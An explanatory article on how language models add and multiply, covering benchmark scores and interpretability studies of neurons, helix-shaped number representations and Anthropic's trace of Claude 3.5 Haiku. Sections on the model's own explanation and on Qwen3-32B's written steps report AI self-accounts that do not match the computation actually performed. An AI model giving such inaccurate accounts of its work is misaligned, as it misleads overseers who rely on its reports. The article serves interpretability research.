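Newer models have replaced those in the Google study. In the most demanding recent test, from October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten other language models the 220 long sums and products that the *Sketchpad* model had solved. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

These models could generate up to 32,768 tokens per problem, which left room for a lot of written working. The scores therefore show that the models could add very long numbers reliably with that room, but not how well they would do without it. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its three wrong answers well before reaching the limit, so it had not run out of tokens.

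The most recent figures for direct answers to long sums come from smaller models with public weights. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B and asked only for the sum. The model got 26% of 35-digit sums and 13% of 50-digit sums right. Asking it to plan and calculate step by step lowered its score at 35 digits to 14%.

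A third prompt gave the model a rule for adding one column at a time and told it to record every step. Accuracy rose to 39% at 35 digits and 28% at 50. The model removed the last digit of each operand correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carries were right in only 49%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. It could not have reached its correct answers by following the steps it wrote. Copying out the shrinking operands may have helped it keep track of which digits belonged together.

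*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without written reasoning, but that five-digit problems were beyond even frontier models. GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, got 95% of five-digit products right after stepwise internalisation. Frontier models are therefore large enough for the task, and more likely fail because general training gives them little practice in producing long products directly.

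The same gap appears outside arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for models to complete it without written reasoning. This length has been doubling about half as fast as the equivalent measure for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to greater ability in a single pass.

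### Many simple rules

Researchers have worked out much more about sums in which every number is a single token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how the general language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J handle short problems with the four basic operations. The problems for Llama3-8B used operands and answers that were whole numbers from 0 to 1,000.

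They first used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that mattered for arithmetic. A few attention heads copied information about the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside these parts with its average, the model kept 96% of its normal score for the correct answer. This shows that they had found the right parts, but it doesn't explain what those parts do.

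Within the MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Many responded to a simple pattern in the problem and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. One neuron was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The total contribution to the score of a possible answer r is roughly:

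score(r) = sum over neurons of (how active the neuron is × how strongly it favours r)

Suppose a second group of neurons favours numbers ending in 8 and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest score even though no neuron favours 158 specifically. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics, and their automated search matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. The matching was loose, since a neuron's strongest responses only had to overlap with a rule by more than 60%. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves.

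Their interventions provide stronger evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on problems the rule applied to, and fell less on other problems. They then switched off neurons for the rules that a particular problem satisfied, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

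Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the mechanism sometimes fails. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that a different mechanism had come first.

### Numbers on a helix

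*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how models represent numbers. The study tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

The hidden state for a number *a* closely fits a combination of nine values: *a* itself, and a cosine and sine for each of four waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The waves are Fourier features like those in networks trained on modular addition. Combined with the linear term *a*, they form a helix, which circles while moving along a line. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as in this example for 36 + 59.

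| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, after removing full turns | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are close to 95 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The last digit is 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles separate neighbouring numbers more clearly, and the straight part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195.

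In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two operands to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model relies on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one operand and then replaced its hidden state with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score 86% as much as restoring the full original hidden state did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

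Kantamneni and Tegmark also wrote formulas for the activity of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, based on waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the neurons' real activity with these formulas preserved about 75% of their performance. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. The representation also explained less about other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

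### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using a large set of features, most of which respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 9. They then tracked how these features affected one another and the answer.

The model used two main paths to reach the answer. One estimated its size, where features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, where a feature for 6 + 9 activated one for sums ending in 5.

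Together, these two results determine the sum. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 into the tens column, because the rough estimate already includes the carry.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the feature for an operand ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the operands' rough size weakened the size path but did not change the last digit. These results confirm that the two paths are partly separate. They don't measure how much of the model's addition the account explains overall. Even the largest set of features reproduced the MLP outputs with an error of about 22%.

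The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that did not look like a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned more than how to complete text in the form "a + b =".

#### The model's own explanation

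When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this explanation as incomplete because it leaves out the lookup features. The paper describes such explanations as "lossy, not false", and potentially useful if researchers check them by other means.

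The model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as its explanation says, but the researchers found a rough estimate where the explanation describes carrying and adding the tens. Their trace was incomplete, so they cannot rule out a carry elsewhere in the network. But the written steps could not have helped produce the answer, because the model wrote them afterward.

### Do the accounts conflict?

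Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two accounts describe the same computation at different levels. The bag of heuristics describes what individual neurons respond to, while the helix describes how the model represents the numbers those neurons take as input. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave in the helix that repeats every two numbers. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 can combine several short waves, and one that responds to a range of answers can use the helix's longest wave and its straight line.

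The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this description, though not exactly. The line and the largest circle give a rough size, and the smaller circles give the last digit. But the Anthropic researchers also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which the four waves do not describe well. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of a larger mechanism.

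Researchers disagree more substantially about how organised the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules that each add a little support for the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages in GPT-J, in which some layers build a representation of the sum and later layers use it. The Anthropic trace also has an order, because the features for the sum depend on earlier lookup features. An ordered process can still contain many neurons that each add a little support for the answer, so evidence of these small contributions doesn't rule out stages.

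#### Whether combined rules are an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm, partly because the heuristics sometimes give wrong answers. But the use of many partial rules does not by itself rule out a robust algorithm. In the modular addition network of He and colleagues, no single neuron computes the sum reliably, yet together the neurons give the correct answer.

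A better test of an algorithm is whether its rules together determine the correct answer for every input. Combining a rough estimate with the last digit passes only if the estimate always narrows the answer to a range of ten numbers or fewer. By this standard, none of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested carried out an exact procedure even for two-digit sums, although Llama3.1-8B came close.

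Such a method also differs from a statistical shortcut, because the last digit and the approximate size are true properties of the sum and remain useful when the problem appears in a different context. Its weakness is limited precision, which matters more as numbers get longer.

### From one token to many

The problems in the internal studies have operands of one token each, so the model doesn't have to match up tokens from two long numbers or pass carries between them. Those two operations caused most errors in the Google study. The model also produces the whole answer at once.

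When a model with three-digit tokens computes 421738 + 316295 = 738033, the first answer token is 738, because 421 + 316 = 737 and the lower three digits carry 1. The model has to determine this carry before writing the second half of the answer. A rough estimate is enough here, because 738 + 295 is clearly more than 1,000.

A rough estimate of size is not enough to decide whether to carry when the second tokens add up to almost exactly 1,000. For example, 421738 + 316261 is 737999, but 421738 + 316262 is 738000. Every column in the second token adds up to 9 in the first sum, while in the second sum the last column adds up to 10 and starts a carry through the other two. Imprecise estimates could therefore explain why errors are common when the carry is this close. Nobody has tested this explanation by tracing a long sum inside one of the models that made these errors.

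These accounts of how models add internally may also apply only to certain tokenisers. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with one digit per token may add differently, as do Kantamneni and Tegmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B work this way, so they must combine tokens even to represent a two-digit number.

One experiment suggests that clearer internal information about short sums is not enough for adding longer numbers. Barman and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on addition, one with extra targets such as the carries and the position of each digit. On sums of numbers up to 999, a probe recovered the last digit of the answer 85% of the time in the version with extra targets and 13% of the time in the other. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The version with extra targets still had only limited success on operands much longer than those in its training.
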